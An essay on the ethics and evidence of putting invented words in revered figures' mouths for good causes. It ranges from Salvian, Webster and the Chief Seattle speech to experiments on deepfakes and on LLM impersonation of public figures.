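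| Share of messages that inventors wrote | Belief after an endorsement |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 54% |
| All | 50% |

The first invented endorsements do the most damage. When a quarter of the messages are invented, genuine endorsements have already lost 12 of their 30 points. A charity that invents one quotation for a good cause may reasonably think it hardly affects the total, but it harms everyone who quotes Nightingale accurately.

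Honest writers can protect themselves by giving a source that readers can check. The line about doing the sick no harm is in *Notes on Hospitals*, so a sceptical reader can look it up and confirm that it is genuine. Locke made a similar point from his experience of other writers' citations, remarking "how little credit the quotations deserve, where the originals are wanting". He also insisted that a claim resting on one witness is no stronger after hundreds have cited it. Ten thousand shares of the unlabelled post are therefore no evidence that Nightingale wrote it.

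These results assume that the audience knows the probabilities and revises its belief by Bayes' rule. Real audiences do this only roughly, if at all, so experiments have to measure how far a name moves them. The results also depend on how likely the audience thought the claim was beforehand. If it was only 1% sure, the same genuine endorsement raises its belief to about 4%. In a story Locke tells, a Dutch ambassador informed the King of Siam that water in Holland sometimes grew hard enough to bear an elephant. The king, who had trusted him until then, concluded that he was lying. The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 also overstate how well a Victorian nurse could judge claims about influenza vaccines. If she would have been as likely to endorse a false claim about them as a true one, even her genuine endorsement should leave a belief that started at 50% unchanged.

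The charity will object most strongly to the words "whatever the truth", because it read the medical evidence first and would not have invented an endorsement of a useless vaccine. This is a good objection. If the charity invented endorsements for 95% of true claims and only 5% of false ones, they would be better evidence than Nightingale's real opinion, and should raise a reader's belief in a claim from 50% to 95%. But the evidence would then be the charity's judgement, and readers can rely on that only if they know whose judgement it is. A careless charity, or a group that opposes vaccination, can print the same name under its own invented sentence, and readers who see only "Florence Nightingale" cannot tell which group wrote it.

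### Signing with the true author's name

A defender may answer that Nightingale's name only gets people to stop and read, and that the reasons in the text persuade them. Locke allowed for something similar. He wrote that modesty in front of a great man may "dispose me, perhaps, for the reception of truth", although the truth itself has to come from proofs and arguments.

We can test this defence by asking what the text would lose if its true author signed it. In *On Old Age*, Cato answers the complaint that old men do nothing useful by comparing them to a steersman, who sits quietly in the stern while younger sailors climb the masts. The comparison would be just as good coming from Cicero. But when Cato says that he has not found old age hard to bear, he seems to be reporting an experience that Cicero, at sixty-two, had yet to have. That claim would lose its force if Cicero made it in his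 own name. In the preface, Cicero effectively identifies himself to Atticus as the author, so Atticus could discount the claim himself.

The charity's speech does worse. The charity can report the deaths at Scutari in its own name without losing anything, because they are a matter of record. But the recommendation would become something like "We think you should have your influenza vaccination before you touch a patient", and a nurse would ask why. The speech contains nothing about how well the vaccine works or how often staff infect patients, so the name cannot be drawing attention to good reasons for vaccination. If the charity added such reasons, it could publish that text in its own name too.

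The charity might still lose readers by signing, because people stop for a famous face sooner than for a charity's logo. A smaller audience would not prove that the charity had been relying on a false belief. The labelled campaign keeps Nightingale's portrait and voice and adds the true author's name, so a charity that only wanted attention should be content with it. If the charity prefers the unlabelled post because readers find it more convincing, it wants them to treat Nightingale's name as evidence.

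Sometimes an author loses authority by speaking through an older name. In 54 BC Cicero was writing a dialogue on the state, set in 129 BC, with the younger Africanus among the speakers. In *Letter 24* he tells his brother Quintus that a friend, Sallustius, heard the first two books and advised him to speak in his own person. Cicero had been consul and handled great affairs of state, so the discussion would have "much greater force" coming from him, while words given to men so long dead would have "an air of unreality". The advice impressed Cicero, but in the end he did not follow it. Reid notes that Africanus is the chief speaker in the finished work. The charity might give Sallustius's advice more weight than Cicero did, because an infection specialist at the local hospital knows far more about influenza vaccination than Nightingale did and can answer questions.

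Cicero also used dead speakers to avoid the events of his own time, so that he would not offend anyone. In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle advises speakers to put a remark in someone else's mouth if it would sound abusive or ill-bred coming from them. Cicero did this in court when he spoke as Appius, and the charity does it in its leaflet when it criticises nurses. "The nurse who refuses vaccination brings the enemy into the ward" is a serious accusation, and a charity would probably hesitate to make it in its own name. If the charity doesn't sign the statement because it fears complaints, the false name protects it from the people it accuses, who have a fair claim to know who is accusing them.

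Readers may also dismiss a good argument because they look down on the person whose name is on it, as Mary Ann Evans had reason to fear when she became George Eliot. Locke writes in the dedication of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that "Things in print must stand and fall by their own worth", but the same dedication asks an earl to protect the book. An author who fears prejudice has good reason to use another name, but it doesn't have to be a revered one.

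The charity could likewise invent a Nurse Brown, make clear that she is a character, and let her describe a winter on the ward. She could be as vivid as Nightingale and explain the evidence for vaccination better, since she would have read it. Cicero decided against using Tithonus as his speaker because a fable would not carry enough weight. If the charity rejects Nurse Brown for the same reason, it wants Nightingale for her authority.

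## False attribution for good ends, from early Christianity to modern campaigns

Salvian of Marseille, a fifth-century priest who published a tract as "Timothy", had to choose, as the charity did, between his own name and a revered one. When a bishop questioned him about it, he defended his decision in a long letter, which contains most of the reasons people still give for attributing invented words to others for a good cause. Haefner, in *A Unique Source for the Study of Ancient Pseudonymity*, knew of no other ancient document in which someone who had written under a false name defended doing so.

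### A tract signed "Timothy"

Salvian had taught at the monastery of Lérins, on an island off the south coast of Gaul, and some of his pupils became bishops. In about 440 he issued *To the Church*, four books against greed. He complained that rich Christians left their property to people who were already wealthy, sometimes even to strangers, and gave little to the poor or the Church. He accused priests and even bishops of the same fault. The tract opens like a New Testament letter, with "Timothy, least of the servants of God" wishing grace and peace to the Church in all the world. The Timothy best known to Christian readers was Paul's companion, to whom Paul addresses two letters in the Bible.

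Salonius, a former pupil who was now bishop of Geneva, asked Salvian why the work carried that name. He warned that without a clear explanation, people might class it among the apocrypha, writings that falsely claimed an apostolic origin. Only Salvian's answer survives, as his ninth letter. Pearse reprints a full English translation in *Salvian, Letter 9, to Salonius*.

In the letter, Salvian never admits to being the author and refers throughout to some writer of the present day. He begins by saying that nobody need suspect the books of being apocryphal, since they deal with current troubles and a living man wrote them. This would reassure anyone who had read the letter, but a reader who had only the tract, with Timothy's greeting at the top, would not know that a living man wrote it.

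Next he argues that the author's name doesn't matter, because people read a book for what it can teach them, and a reader who has benefited from it has no reason to ask who wrote it. He quotes the angel Raphael in the Book of Tobit, who answers a question about his family by asking whether Tobit wants a family or a hired man. Haefner finds this funny because Raphael was concealing his identity.

Salvian then says that the author kept his name off the book to avoid praise, since Christ told his followers to do good in secret. But the main reason, he says, was that the author considered himself unimportant and feared that his name would deprive a useful book of its authority. Readers nowadays, Salvian writes, "do not consider so much what they read as whom they read".

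Finally he explains the choice of Timothy. The author was so scrupulous that he worried about even small lies, so he looked for a precedent and found one in Luke, who addressed his Gospel and the Acts of the Apostles to Theophilus, a name that means "love of God". Timothy means "honour of God", so readers who see that Timothy has written to the Church should understand that somebody wrote for the honour of God.

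### Where the defence breaks down

The first two arguments about names seem to contradict each other. If a name makes no difference, Salvian could have used his own. He might reply that names should not matter but that foolish readers think they do. That is consistent, but it means he is exploiting the habit he condemns. A charity that deplores celebrity worship and then invents a quotation from Nightingale does the same.

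Modesty is a good reason to publish anonymously, but not to use somebody else's name. The precedent from Luke doesn't fit either, because Theophilus is the person Luke writes to, and whatever the name means, it doesn't mislead anyone about who wrote the Gospel.

Bart Ehrman, a historian of early Christianity, argues that the last two arguments conflict. In a blog post drawn from his book *Forgery and Counterforgery*, he points out that Salvian wanted a name with more authority than his own, yet claims to have picked one purely for its meaning. If "Timothy" were only a play on words, its bearer would be as obscure as Salvian was. The name could carry authority only if readers thought of Paul's companion. Ehrman therefore regards the tract as a forgery whose author was caught. He says "Timothy" is no more a pen name than "Stephen King" would be if he published a book of his own under that name.

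Roger Pearse, who writes about early Christian texts, rejects this reading. Ehrman describes Salonius as upset and incensed, but Pearse finds no sign of this in the letter and notes that Salvian later dedicated a book to Salonius. Pearse also thinks Ehrman has misunderstood the argument about authority. In Pearse's view, Salvian wanted to avoid the disadvantage of his own name, and almost any other name would do, since a book by an unknown Timothy might turn out to be by somebody important.

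That would explain why Salvian used a pen name, but not why he chose this one or wrote a greeting in the style of an apostle. In a separate post, Pearse concedes that addressing the whole Church was impudent for a humble monk but perfectly acceptable for an apostle. He suggests that Salvian may also have feared revenge from the powerful people he attacked, though an invented "Marcus" would have hidden him just as well. He concludes that nobody can know what Salvian had in mind. Patheos quotes Armin Baum, who says that Salvian claimed his fiction was transparent and therefore harmless, but that this claim may not be fully convincing. Salvian most likely wanted readers to think of Paul's companion Timothy, whether or not he expected them to keep believing that Timothy was the author.

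Much depends on when readers first saw the letter. It survives only alongside the tract, usually at the front, and Pearse argues that Salvian put it there himself before the work circulated widely. On that view, Salonius saw an early copy, and his question prompted Salvian to add the letter as an explanation. Ehrman replies, in a passage Pearse quotes, that the letter answers an objection to a tract already in circulation, and that a later scribe could have put the two together. Even if Pearse is right, Salvian kept Timothy's name on the tract.

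Scholars similarly disagree about the many early Christian works written in the names of apostles. Harland, in *“Forgery” (deceit) or “pseudonymity” (admiration)*, objects to calling all of them forgeries. Followers of Pythagoras wrote in his name to honour him and to show what he would say if he were still alive, and Harland thinks most of these Christian writers had similar intentions. Lincicum, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Patristics*, largely sides with Ehrman, arguing that people in antiquity condemned forgeries as deceptive whenever they uncovered them. The two positions can be combined, because a writer who chose Pythagoras's name out of sincere admiration could still want readers to believe that Pythagoras wrote the book.

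### A priest who loved Paul

Tertullian, a North African writer, mentions an earlier case in a treatise on baptism from around 200. A priest in the Roman province of Asia, in what is now western Turkey, had written a book about Paul and a woman named Thecla. When others exposed him, he confessed he had done it out of love for Paul. In the translation Haefner gives, the priest then lost his office. Coogan and Moss (2024), in *The Textual Demiurge*, translate the phrase as "retired from his position", which leaves it unclear whether anyone forced him out.

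Coogan and Moss also point out that the *Acts of Paul and Thecla* does not name an author, and that Tertullian accuses the priest of fabricating the book but does not use the language of deception. If they are right, the priest made up things for Paul to say and do but did not sign Paul's name to anything. The charity would be doing the same if it published an anonymous life of Nightingale in which she persuades the doctors at Scutari to vaccinate their patients. Nobody would think she had written the book, but many readers would come away with a false idea of her views.

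Tertullian told the story because some Christians were citing Thecla's example to show that women could teach and baptise, and he wanted to stop them. His motive explains why he drew attention to the priest's confession, but it doesn't make his report untrue. It also shows that people were still relying on the book after its author had confessed. Many readers today would sympathise more with those women than with Tertullian, so whether the book served a good end depends on the values of the period in which it is judged.

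Neither priest, as far as we know, argued that it is right to deceive people for their own good, although the idea was familiar. In the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates say that rulers must make "considerable use of falsehood and deception" to benefit their subjects. Lincicum quotes the passage and suggests that some early Christian writers may have reasoned the same way, since many people accepted that a doctor could mislead a patient or a general an enemy. We have little evidence either way, because a forger who explained his aims would have given himself away. Salvian certainly did not use the argument, since he insisted that his author feared even small lies.

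Neither the priest in Marseille nor a health charity could claim Plato's permission to lie, because Plato reserves it for rulers and regards a private citizen who lies to them as doing serious wrong. In Plato's own example, the rulers secretly rig a lottery that decides which citizens will have children together, so that those who do badly will blame their luck. People might object to this because citizens who suffer from an unwise choice would not know that anyone had made one.

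### Webster's speech for John Adams

The former American presidents John Adams and Thomas Jefferson both died on 4 July 1826, the fiftieth anniversary of the Declaration of Independence. On 2 August, Congressman Daniel Webster gave a eulogy for them to a packed hall in Boston. Widmer (2026), in *From The Living Declaration*, reprints its most famous part, in which Webster recreates the debate of 1776. An unnamed delegate argues that Congress should wait. Webster says that it fell to Adams to reply, and that "He would commence with his accustomed directness and earnestness." Webster then speaks as Adams: "Sink or swim, live or die, survive or perish, I give my hand".

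This was an open invention of the kind Cicero had used with Appius. The audience could see Webster, and his use of "would" made clear that he was imagining the speech. His version also suited Adams well, and Widmer notes that the imagined words often echoed real ones. A few days before Adams died, a clergyman asked him for a toast to be read out on the Fourth of July. Adams offered "Independence forever!" and refused to add a word. Webster ended the speech with that toast. He also had Adams predict that later generations would celebrate with bonfires and illuminations, as the real Adams had done in a letter to his wife in July 1776.

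The city council ordered seven thousand printed copies. Readers could not see Webster, so they had to rely on the sentence that introduces the speech. Several paragraphs in the first person follow it, inside quotation marks, without another reminder. Anyone who copied out the passage from "Sink or swim" onwards would leave out the only sign that Webster had composed it.

Some people took the speech for a record of what Adams said. In 1846 Webster answered a correspondent who had asked whether it was genuine. He explained that Congress had debated behind closed doors, that no text of Adams's speech survived, and that he had written this one himself at home in Boston. His letter does not show how many others had assumed the speech was genuine without asking.

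The mistake did little harm to Adams, who did argue for independence in Congress. But it misled readers about the evidence, because they thought they had a transcript of a debate that nobody had transcribed. A sceptical reader who looked up the closing words would even have found that Adams had said them.

### Chief Seattle and the film script

In 1854 Chief Seattle, leader of the Suquamish and Duwamish peoples of the Pacific Northwest, gave a speech to white settlers and officials. The only account by someone who claimed to have heard it is Henry A. Smith's, published in a newspaper in 1887. Welch (2024), in *Interpretations of Chief siaʔɬs speech and character*, explains that Smith said he had translated the speech from Chinook Jargon, a trading language, and that his Victorian English casts doubt on his accuracy. So even in the earliest version, much of the wording may be Smith's.

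The famous version came much later. According to LareDOS News' *It's the 50th anniversary of Earth Day* (2020), the classicist William Arrowsmith read his modernised text of Smith's speech at an Earth Day rally in Austin, Texas, in 1970, believing it to be Seattle's. Ted Perry, a screenwriter working on *Home*, a film about ecology for the Southern Baptist Convention, was in the crowd and got a copy. According to Kerr's *Oft-quoted "Speech" of Chief Seattle a Myth*, Perry wanted to bring Seattle into the modern world and imagine what he would say there. This is eidolopoeia in the terms of the ancient handbooks, and the charity does the same with Nightingale.

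| Date | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1854 | Seattle's speech | No transcript survives |
| 1887 | Smith's version | Victorian English, more than thirty years after the event |
| 1931–32 | Versions by Clarence Bagley and John Rich | Further alterations |
| 1969 | Arrowsmith's version | Modern English |
| 1971–72 | Perry's script for *Home* | A largely new speech about the environment |
| 1974 | A handout at the Spokane Expo | A shortened form of Perry's script |
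| Later | An anonymous booklet and other reprints | More changes, by people who did not give their names |

The Center for Inquiry (1999), the source for the later stages, lists several versions derived from the script. By the time of the handout, the words appeared without the film, whose viewers might at least have wondered who wrote the script.

Perry did not intend to deceive anyone. *Truth of Chief Seattle* reports that he asked Arrowsmith's permission and described his own text as fiction, and Seattle's Museum of History and Industry adds that he expected a credit. The producer wanted a distinguished American Indian chief to deliver a statement of concern for the environment, and the finished film did not name Perry as the writer. *Truth of Chief Seattle* says that the producers neglected to credit him, while other accounts say they left his name out deliberately to make the speech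 seem more authentic. In either case, the audience was left believing that Seattle had written the words.

Perry wrote the line "The earth does not belong to man; man belongs to the earth", which people have quoted as Seattle's ever since. He also had Seattle claim to have seen a thousand buffaloes rotting on the prairie after white men shot them from a train. *Just Too Good to Be True*, a Newsweek article, notes that Seattle lived in the Pacific Northwest and never saw a buffalo. It also quotes Her Many Horses, an official of the Oglala Sioux tribe, who heard the speech on television and felt uneasy: "It made me feel good, but it seemed too perfect." Snopes quotes the historian David Buerge, who called Seattle "our greatest manufactured prophet".

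The film's change to what Seattle says about religion was more serious but attracted less attention. In Smith's version, the only account we have, Seattle doubts that his people and the settlers can have the same God. Welch notes that in the film he affirms that they do, which suited a Baptist sponsor. The screenplay also attributed modern environmentalism to Seattle, but his real views on that subject are uncertain. On religion it reversed the view in Smith's account, so viewers who thought they were listening respectfully to a Native American leader heard the opposite of what he reportedly said.

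### How a label disappears

A text can lose the explanation of its false attribution as it is copied. *Some notes on the transmission of Salvian's "Ad Ecclesiam" and Letter 9* (Pearse, 2013) describes the surviving manuscripts of Salvian's tract. One from the ninth or tenth century has Timothy's greeting but not the letter that explains it. Another goes back to a sixth-century editor who shortened the tract by about a fifth, and it contains a different preface, which its heading credits to "Bishop Timothy". Pearse suggests that the letter sometimes went missing because it was short and on the first leaf, where it could easily come loose.

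Other copies kept the letter, but the tract was still misattributed. A printed edition of 1528 includes the letter under Salvian's name but titles the tract as a work by Bishop Timothy, although the writer Gennadius had listed it among Salvian's works about a thousand years earlier. Salvian is partly to blame, since he wrote several pages about the author without identifying him. A label on the charity's poster would have the same flaw if it explained at length why the words honour Nightingale but didn't say that the charity wrote them.

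Labels are easy to lose because writers put them outside the passage that people want to copy. Salvian's was a separate letter, Webster's was a sentence before the speech, and Perry's would have been a line in the credits. Few of the people who passed these texts on were trying to deceive anyone. They copied the part they liked, and most of them believed it. A charity that publishes a stirring speech on a poster should expect people to share it without the label.

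The charity also can't count on somebody noticing a false attribution. Salonius happened to know Salvian, the priest in Asia confessed, and Perry's script mentioned a buffalo, an error that helped expose it. A well-meant invention with no such error, by someone who kept quiet, could still be circulating under the wrong name, so we can't infer from the known cases how often people find out. Language models make detection harder, because anyone can now ask one to check a speech for anachronisms before publishing it. This improves the history but also removes the errors that would reveal the invention.

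The honest cases and the others can share the same good motives. Perry and his producers presumably both wanted people to stop poisoning the planet, but Perry was willing to have his name on the speech and the producers released it without one. Salvian and Webster both hoped to inspire their audiences, but only Webster spoke the words as their author. A sincere motive can also hide self-interest. Pearse quotes Eva Sanford, a translator of Salvian, who found it hard not to see some self-interest in the Church's constant appeals to the rich to give it all their goods and so win forgiveness. Salvian, a priest, may have cared deeply about his readers' souls, but he was also asking for donations to the Church in another man's name.

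An AI system that writes a Nightingale speech has no more control than Perry did over how others present it. The best it can do is put the label in the wording of the speech itself, so that an editor would have to rewrite the speech to remove it. Nightingale could say, "I never saw an influenza vaccine, but the charity that wrote this speech for me thinks I would have had one," instead of "If I were on your ward this winter, I would have my influenza vaccination."

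## What experiments show about invented speeches by real people

The historical cases show that people can go on believing for decades that an invented speech is real, but they don't show how much the name attached to it changed anyone's mind. Researchers have begun to measure this, mostly with deepfakes, which are computer-generated videos or recordings of a real person appearing to say something they never said. So far the videos have persuaded people less than one might expect, and plain text has often persuaded them more.

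### Victims who speak for a cause

In *Let the Dead Talk* (2023), an early test of well-meant deepfakes, the communication researchers Hang Lu and Haoran Chu used videos about drunk driving and domestic violence. According to *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 deepfake studies by Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), participants watched speakers whom Lu and Chu described as dead, then answered questions about their support for policies, their willingness to campaign, and how realistic, moving and disrespectful the videos seemed. The sample was about 2,000 people, according to *New Deepfake Research*, a digest of press coverage on the trivia site WTF Fun Fact.

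Kumar (2023) reports in *Deepfakes for Good*, an account of a talk by Lu, that the videos had a negative effect on persuasion about policy for both issues. Support was higher among viewers who found the video realistic, identified with the speaker, or felt compassion or surprise. People who already want stricter drink-driving laws may feel more for a victim, so this doesn't show that a more realistic video would have won more support.

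Ching and colleagues report that participants considered the resurrections disrespectful. Kumar adds that viewers' sense of desecration was unrelated to their support for the policies. Together, these reports suggest that offence on behalf of the dead does not explain the drop. According to the trivia site, the researchers blamed a general distrust of deepfakes.

The speakers were ordinary people, and any authority they had came from what had supposedly happened to them. The study is therefore more relevant to the AI-generated Christopher Pelkey, who addressed the court that sentenced his killer, than to Nightingale. Ching and colleagues also report no comparison with another medium, so the same words on paper might have worked better, or just as badly.

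In *Fighting fake news with fake faces*, Lu tested deepfakes that showed a source of misinformation taking back their own false claims. The online experiment had 1,346 participants and compared serious, humorous and satirical versions with a control condition. All three versions reduced false beliefs relative to the control, but support for policy did not differ. Among the source's supporters, the humorous video corrected beliefs better than the satirical one.

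This is the equivalent of a charity fabricating a video in which a famous opponent of vaccination recants. The words are true and the cause is good, but the speech contradicts what the person has said. A viewer who thought the retraction was real would learn more about the subject but be misled about the person. The corrected facts may also explain most of the effect. To attribute it to the famous speaker, a researcher would need another group that heard the same correction from an ordinary narrator.

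### Einstein and Curie on video and on paper

Two experiments used figures whom most people revere. In the preprint *Resurrecting Historical Figures*, 813 people with an average age of 37 were given a life story told in the voice of either Albert Einstein or Marie Curie. Some watched a deepfake video and others read the same words. The researchers then measured "transportation", the feeling of being absorbed in a story, and several reactions that usually accompany persuasion.

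Readers felt more transported than viewers, which in turn led them to give higher ratings for realism, credibility, identification with the speaker and enjoyment, and made them more willing to share the story. Einstein inspired more identification and enjoyment than Curie.

The phrase "through that difference" refers to a statistical model with two links. The first link, that the story's format changes how absorbed people feel, is fairly secure because the experiment controlled the format. The second link is an association between absorption and credibility, along with the other reactions. The experiment did not control how absorbed each person felt, so the causation might partly run the other way, with people becoming absorbed because they found the story credible.

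Every participant in the study saw a revered name, so the study can measure the effect of adding a face but not how the name itself changes the way people receive the words. Comparing Einstein with Curie doesn't isolate the effect of the name either, because their life stories differ. The stories also gave no advice, and someone could enjoy Einstein's account of his childhood but still ignore his advice about influenza.

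María Soto-Sanfiel and Gina Fu followed people for longer in *Deepfaking the Past* (2026). In two sessions a week apart, 332 Americans either read first-person accounts by the same two scientists or watched them as deepfakes. Readers remembered more than viewers and rated the accounts as more truthful, both immediately and a week later. Both groups' truth ratings fell over the week, but viewers' ratings fell faster.

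People who enjoy thinking hard gave higher truth ratings in both formats, meaning they were more inclined than others to accept what an invented Einstein or Curie told them. That is good if the account was accurate, but it doesn't seem to support Soto-Sanfiel and Fu's conclusion that analytical audiences resist the realism of synthetic media. Participants under thirty gave the lowest ratings, possibly because they have seen more deepfakes, though the study cannot confirm that.

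Other research gives little support to the idea that video is uniquely deceptive. In a survey experiment from autumn 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724, researchers placed a fabricated political scandal in a simulated Facebook feed. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the scandal deceived 42% of people as video, 44% as audio and 42% as text. Ching and colleagues found six studies that compared deepfakes with other formats, and the results conflicted. Two found deepfakes more credible than text, two found them no more credible, and two found that they created false memories about as often as text did.

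According to the University of Texas at San Antonio, a meta-analysis by Kang and Valadez of 24 experiments with more than 20,000 participants found that deepfakes did not always deceive people but consistently heightened emotion compared with text or traditional video. A charity might therefore prefer a deepfake if it wants nurses to feel something, but it has no clear reason to use one to change what they believe.

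### Imitating the panel of *Question Time*

A written speech is the charity's cheapest option and the one that language models handle best. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) tested how well such imitations pass as genuine. They took 520 answers that 112 public figures gave on *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which a panel answers questions from the audience. Half of the panellists in the source material were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people and doctors.

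The researchers then asked GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer the same questions in the voice of each person. They gave it only the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article and an instruction to mimic them in about 200 words. In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British adults rated the real and imitated answers. The participants knew the material came from *Question Time*, but not that a model had written some of it.

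Participants rated how likely it was that the named person had really given the answer, how well it addressed the question, and how logically it flowed. The table shows how much they preferred the imitations. A score of 0 means real and imitated answers did equally well, and a score of 1 means the imitation won every comparison that was not a tie.

| What participants saw | Authenticity | Relevance | Coherence |
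|---|---|---|---|
| One answer and the speaker's name | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| The real and imitated answers side by side | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| One answer, the name and a short biography | 0.25 | Not rated | Not rated |

People found the imitation more authentic than the real answer, though less decisively when they could compare the two or read about the speaker. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the panellists were talking live on national television and dodged questions more often, while the model produced tidy prose. The researchers found that neither length nor spelling errors explained the result.

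Only seven of the 248 participants who left comments said they became suspicious because the answers were so coherent. Her Many Horses had a similar reaction to Chief Seattle's supposed speech, which seemed to her "too perfect".

Participants accepted the model's answers even though they did not sound much like the speakers. The real panellists said things like "I think" far more often, while the model used a wider vocabulary and repeated more words from the question. Modern readers of a transcript seem to demand much less of an imitation than Theon demanded of his pupils.

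The opinions were a bigger problem. Participants judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from the real answer. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of these 255 pairs and found that in 13 of them the model had taken a different position from the speaker. If that share holds for the rest, the model misstated the speaker's position in about 13% of all its answers (26% of 49%). Authenticity ratings were barely related to whether the content matched, so readers could not be relied on to notice. It would be even harder for them with Nightingale and influenza vaccines, because there is no real opinion to compare.

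In one part of the experiment, some participants saw a real answer attributed to a randomly chosen panellist, with that person's biography. They rated it as less authentic than participants who saw it under the right name did, with an effect of 0.39. People evidently use what they know about someone when they judge whether a speech is genuine.

But the researchers asked whether the person had said it, not whether participants agreed with it. A reader can be certain that a politician said something and still think it nonsense. The researchers also didn't tell the model which side to take, and they say that future work should test doing so. The charity specifies the conclusion in its request, which might make the imitation less convincing.

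### What a label changes

A label can correct a reader's belief about who wrote a speech, and it can also weaken the speech's effect on the reader's views about vaccination. The argument that honesty requires labels depends only on the first effect, but a charity deciding whether to use them will care more about the second.

The first effect may depend on how people feel about the speaker. As its title indicates, *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports that labels help most when the audience dislikes the person shown, which is a problem for revered figures, whose audiences are friendly almost by definition. Ching and colleagues describe a study by Ng in which viewers were more likely to accept a deepfake of a politician as authentic if they considered that politician trustworthy. Nightingale's admirers may therefore be the most likely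 to believe the unlabelled post and the least helped by a notice on the poster.

Some evidence suggests that a disclaimer need not ruin a message. Lu and Yuan made deepfake parodies about climate change and randomly showed them with or without a disclaimer. Kumar reports that the parodies seemed to do more for policy support with the disclaimer than without it, though they had little effect overall. Viewers also expect a parody to be invented, so a disclaimer might still spoil a solemn appeal from a dead nurse.

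Emotional tone may matter too. *Deepfake smiles matter less* describes an experiment on faces that participants presumed were AI-generated. Angry faces kept their effect, while smiles had less influence on people's immediate emotional responses, although people later evaluated them more intensely. The researchers suggest that labels could weaken positive content more than negative content. The study used faces, not speeches, but if its result carries over, a label would weaken a kindly Nightingale more than the accusing one in the leaflet, which would give charities that label their work a reason to make it harsher.

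An invented speech can harm the reputation of the person portrayed even when people don't believe it. In another study that Ching and colleagues review, Hameleers and others showed people a deepfake of a politician making statements at odds with his politics. Participants thought worse of him even though they did not rate the video as credible. The labelled campaign could harm Nightingale's reputation in the same way.

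People may also forget a label before they forget the message. In what psychologists call the sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive as people stop connecting it with a reason to discount it. A nurse who reads the poster in October might remember in December that Nightingale favoured vaccination but forget who said so. None of the 22 studies Ching and colleagues reviewed measured anything after the first session. Soto-Sanfiel and Fu later did, and found that belief declined over a week, but they compared formats, not labels.

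In the poll at the end of the *Question Time* experiment, more than 85% of participants said that any use of AI in public debate should be made explicit. This is good evidence that audiences expect to be told, whatever effect labels have on persuasion.

### Separating the name from the words

The charity's case depends on Nightingale's name persuading people who would be unmoved by the same reasons without it. None of these experiments tested this. The Einstein and Curie studies changed the format but kept the name, Herbold and colleagues changed the name but did not measure agreement, and Lu and Chu's videos did not use a revered name.

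Research on persuasive chatbots does not fill the gap. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) compared a neutral conversation with four other kinds, including one built on role-play. Two weeks later, among 444 people, the role-play group scored 0.034 lower than the neutral group on the study's measure of perceptions (95% confidence interval −0.109 to 0.042). The interval includes zero, so there is no sign of a lasting effect. The other three kinds of conversation did no better. Even a large effect would not have shown that the speaker's identity mattered, because a role-play differs from a neutral conversation in what the model says as well as in who it pretends to be.

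To test the premise, the charity could write one set of reasons for vaccination and show it to four groups of hospital staff. The first group would see the text under the charity's name, the second would see it as a labelled speech by Nightingale, and the third would see the same speech without the label. The fourth would read it as the words of Nurse Brown, with a notice that she is fictional.

| Groups compared | What a difference would measure |
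|---|---|
| Charity's name and labelled Nightingale | What her voice adds when readers know she did not write the words |
| Labelled and unlabelled Nightingale | What readers' mistake about the author adds |
| Labelled Nightingale and Nurse Brown | What reverence adds to a vivid character |

The second comparison matters most for the ethical argument. If the unlabelled speech does no better than the labelled one, the charity gains nothing from the deception and has no excuse for it. If it does much better, a defender can point to a real benefit, but one that depends on a false belief.

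The study would have to be large. Suppose half of one group books a vaccination. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55% in another group, at the usual 5% significance level, the charity would need about 1,560 people in each group, or more than 6,000 in all. It should also count bookings as well as ask about intentions. When Ching and colleagues searched the literature in April 2024, they found no deepfake experiment that measured vaccine uptake, voting or any other real-life behaviour. The claim that an invented speech would prevent serious illness therefore goes well beyond the studies they reviewed.

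Critics have slightly better evidence for their premise that invented speeches make people doubt genuine ones. The earlier Bayes' rule calculation showed why a rational audience would react this way. Ching and colleagues cite an experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick in which a deepfake increased mistrust of news on social media. They also cite one by Ahmed and others in which deepfakes of public figures changed how people judged real information about those figures. Neither experiment tested whether a fake quotation from a revered figure lowers trust in her genuine ones, and a single well-meant leaflet might have no measurable effect.

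Anyone who runs the four-group experiment will have to let some participants temporarily believe that Nightingale wrote the text. Herbold and colleagues misled their participants in a similar way, with the approval of a university ethics committee, and at the end showed each person which answers the model had written. People who see the unlabelled post online get no such explanation.

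## Whether an invented speech is manipulation

If the charity posted its Nightingale speech without the label, someone would probably accuse it of manipulating nurses. The charity might reply that vaccination protects patients, that it sincerely believes this, and that it forced no one to do anything. Whether the accusation is fair depends partly on what manipulation is, which philosophers still dispute.

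The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, starts from the usual view that manipulation is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. But plenty of harmless influence, such as dressing up for a job interview, is also neither, so a definition has to separate manipulation from the rest. Noggle is a party to the dispute. He and Shlomo Cohen each published a book on the subject in 2025, and De Marco and Davies's *Manipulation* announced two issues of the Journal of Practical Ethics on Noggle and Cohen's disagreement, scheduled for September 2026 and March 2027.

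### Influence that escapes reason or notice

If a cinema flashed "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to see, and the audience bought Coke without thinking about it, that would be a clear case of manipulation, because the message would change what people do without any input from their own deliberation. Subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work this well. Some philosophers have thought of all manipulation as influence that bypasses reason in this way. Taken strictly, this view excludes guilt trips, flattery and most lies, since people think about what they hear before they give in. It also excludes all four versions of the Nightingale speech, since a nurse who believes the leaflet and books a vaccination has reasoned well from a false premise.

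Under a looser version, any influence that brings non-rational factors into a person's deliberation is manipulation. This includes the charity's use of a familiar face, but also graphic pictures of diseased lungs that give smokers no new information, and few people would call those pictures manipulative.

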